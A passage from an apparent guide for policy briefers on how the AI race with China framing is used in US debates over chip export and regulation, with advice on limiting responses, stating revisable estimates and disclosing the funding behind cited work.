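| New facts | The policy changes when the facts behind the framing change | The policy stays and officials find another reason |
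| Comparison | Similar officials who heard another framing chose differently | They chose the same |

The race framing did not settle whether the United States should sell Nvidia chips to China, because supporters could describe the sales as a way to win the race. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration also decided to resume sales of some Nvidia chips to China, which angered national security experts. Supporters could make the same argument for the later H200 sales.

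Timing also suggests that some companies use the race with China as an excuse to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri quotes, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook therefore had this argument ready to use against competition law years before anyone proposed to regulate advanced AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a critical asset for American AI firms, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how their leaders promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

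But an argument that someone uses as an excuse can still persuade others. A chief executive who never wanted regulation may convince an undecided senator. To detect that, researchers would need to know what the senator planned to do before hearing the argument. A briefer can collect a little of this evidence by asking officials to write down their preferred policy before and after the briefing.

### Checks for a briefer

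Briefers should pair each claim about a threat with a limit on the response. EFF, a digital rights group, did this in a 2018 white paper for the defence community. It warned that AI systems were easy to manipulate and lacked common sense, and proposed keeping them away from target selection, fire control and most command systems for the near future. A current briefing might say, "AI is helping criminals break into hospital networks. That justifies paying for faster repairs, but not letting our own AI attack the criminals without a human decision." A briefer who asks for an emergency power should say when it would end and who could review it.

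The briefer should also say what evidence would lower the estimate and set a date for reviewing it. For example, the briefer could say, "We think this model could help a novice make a pathogen. If a controlled laboratory trial with current models finds no meaningful benefit by next December, we will lower our estimate." The trial has to be large enough to detect a benefit, or a failure to find one will mean little. Giving a probability also helps. If the official heard that the risk was 5%, the fact that nothing happened does not by itself make the warning a false alarm.

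Finally, the briefer should say who paid for each work cited and who employs its writers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disclose that the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, where they both work, supported their study. They also note that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China, founded an AI investment firm. Abiri teaches at Peking University, which an American defence audience will want to know even though it doesn't make his argument wrong. The briefer should give the same information about sceptics, including any whose employer sells AI to the armed forces.
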